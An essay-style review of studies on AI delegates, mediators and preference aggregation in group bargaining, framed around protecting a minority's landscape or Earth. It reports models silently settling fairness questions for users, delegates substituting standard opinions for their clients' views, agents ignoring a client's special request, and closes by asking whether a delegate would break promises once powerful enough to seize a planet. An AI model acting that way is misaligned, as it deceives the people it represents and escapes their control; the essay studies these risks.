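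Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose that a mediator influence which agents people choose. They use data from 13 older models that bargained in pairs over how to divide a gain, averaged over many kinds of negotiation. If two people each choose the model that serves them best given the other's choice, their combined score is about 0.073. Limiting them to certain Gemini models would raise it by 11%. Recommending a pair of models, and offering vouchers if both people follow the advice, would raise it by 30%, and the vouchers would cost about a tenth of the original score.

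These gains are calculated from what rational users would choose, and they are sensitive to small changes in which models the mediator allows. If the mediator left one outdated Gemini model available, Alice and Bob might both choose it and do worse than with no restriction. The data also concern a private gain that two parties can split. A mediator for the landscape would have to decide whether a stubborn delegate was blocking agreement or faithfully representing someone who would never sell.

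People don't always prefer the kind of AI help that gets the best results. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. They played one game with an AI adviser, one with an AI coach that commented on their plans, and one with an AI delegate that could trade for them. Only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gain. Players who didn't use the delegate also benefited, because they received better offers. Yet 44% of participants preferred the adviser and only 19% preferred the delegate.

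The human players often changed or ignored good suggestions from the adviser, which helps explain why the delegate did better. But the experimenters set what each chip was worth to each player, so the delegate couldn't misunderstand its client. People would have better reason to keep control over the sale of a landscape, since nobody can give a delegate an exact figure for what the landscape means to them.

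### Adding or multiplying

A coordinator that acts for everyone must decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults to choose the best compromise among three health proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one case, one proposal would make medical visits $1 cheaper for one group and $101 cheaper for the other two, while another would make them $51 cheaper for all three.

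| | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Savings of $1, $101 and $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Savings of $51 each | 153 | 132,651 |

In the main set of cases where the largest sum and the largest product pointed to different proposals, people chose the one with the larger product, as the Nash solution would, 54% of the time when they saw only numbers and 67% to 76% of the time with charts. They chose the larger sum at most 18% of the time. GPT-4 preferred the larger product even more strongly. But when one proposal had both the largest sum and the largest product, GPT-4 did no better than guessing in three of the four versions of the main test, so it probably wasn't just calculating the products and picking the largest.

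The survey suggests that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing. It is weaker evidence about the landscape example, because the survey's groups were equal in size and each had its own savings. People might judge differently if they had to weigh two parties' love of a view against a small benefit to eight others.

Newer models can do the arithmetic but disagree on which method to use for combining preferences. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three models two users' ratings of five options. In one case, the users rated one option 1 and 9 and another 4 and 4. The first has the larger sum, while the second has the larger product and is better for the less satisfied user. When the users let the model decide, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose the first and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the second.

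Across 600 such conflicts with invented ratings, GPT chose the larger sum 79% of the time, Claude 53% and Qwen 81%. With real film ratings, the figures were 58%, 41% and 86%. All three followed either method perfectly when told which one to use. In a separate test, repeating a question changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases. Whether a minority's landscape survives could therefore depend on which model is used, or even on which run of the same model.

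When users kept the choice of method for themselves, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked which one to use. When users didn't mention the method, the models simply picked an option at least 93% of the time. People who share a coordinator may never learn that it has settled a question about fairness for them.

Letting a model choose how to combine people's preferences might be better than a majority vote. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026), a model made this choice for several kinds of groups. For groups that contained a minority, people thought the model's choices reflected more consensus than majority rule did. The study included only four such groups, and the model added up the ratings in two of them.

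### Statements that a group can accept

AI can also help people agree without bargaining for them. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system, writes statements that a group might endorse on contested issues. One model drafts many statements from the participants' written opinions, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. A ranked voting method then picks a winner. Participants criticise the winning statement, and the system writes new versions. According to the abstract of *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the study's 5,734 participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators.

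*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them. After participants criticised these statements, the revised versions gave minority views more than their proportional weight. Designers could also strengthen minorities by changing the voting method.

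However, a statement is easier to share than a landscape, because two sentences in ten can reflect the views of people who love a valley, while the valley must be either preserved or lost. Some critics also doubt that AI should aim for agreement at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the kind of free discussion Habermas had in mind.

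People still have to write their own opinions for the Habermas Machine, but *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates write and rank statements for absent users. The delegates' opinions were more alike when they relied on stored notes about their users (average similarity 0.745) than when they interviewed the users about the topic first (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

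The comparison is tentative because only 33 of the opinions came from interviews, and the users interviewed may not have been typical. But if delegates tend to replace their clients' views with their own standard answers, an unusual wish, such as to protect a landscape someone loves, could disappear before the bargaining starts, and no bargaining or voting rule could then take it into account.

### When there is only one attempt

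Paliskara and colleagues reran group food orders in which Opus 5 agents had failed to honour the special request. With no changes, 46% of the reruns succeeded. With a rule that stopped agents from placing an order until they had read their messages, 73% did. This is a useful improvement for food orders, but the remaining failures would matter much more if the request were to leave Earth alone, because the negotiation could not be repeated once someone had taken the planet apart.

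Short tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. Unread messages and missing final payments could spoil an agreement about a planet as easily as a minor one, and designers can now check for both. More capable AI negotiators may not make these mistakes, but even a perfect record in a small experiment is weak evidence about an agreement that has to last.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, reached the target in all 110 of its games across the different levels of risk. Even if its groups failed 1% of the time, they would have about a one-in-three chance of such a record, since 0.99¹¹⁰ ≈ 0.33. If the agreement to spare Earth had the same 1% chance of failing each century, the planet would have only a 37% chance of surviving for 10,000 years.

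The players in that game also had equal power throughout. In a bargain over Earth, one party might later become strong enough to take the planet by force. Even if a delegate had kept every promise in ten-round games, nobody would have tested whether it would still do so when tempted by that much power.
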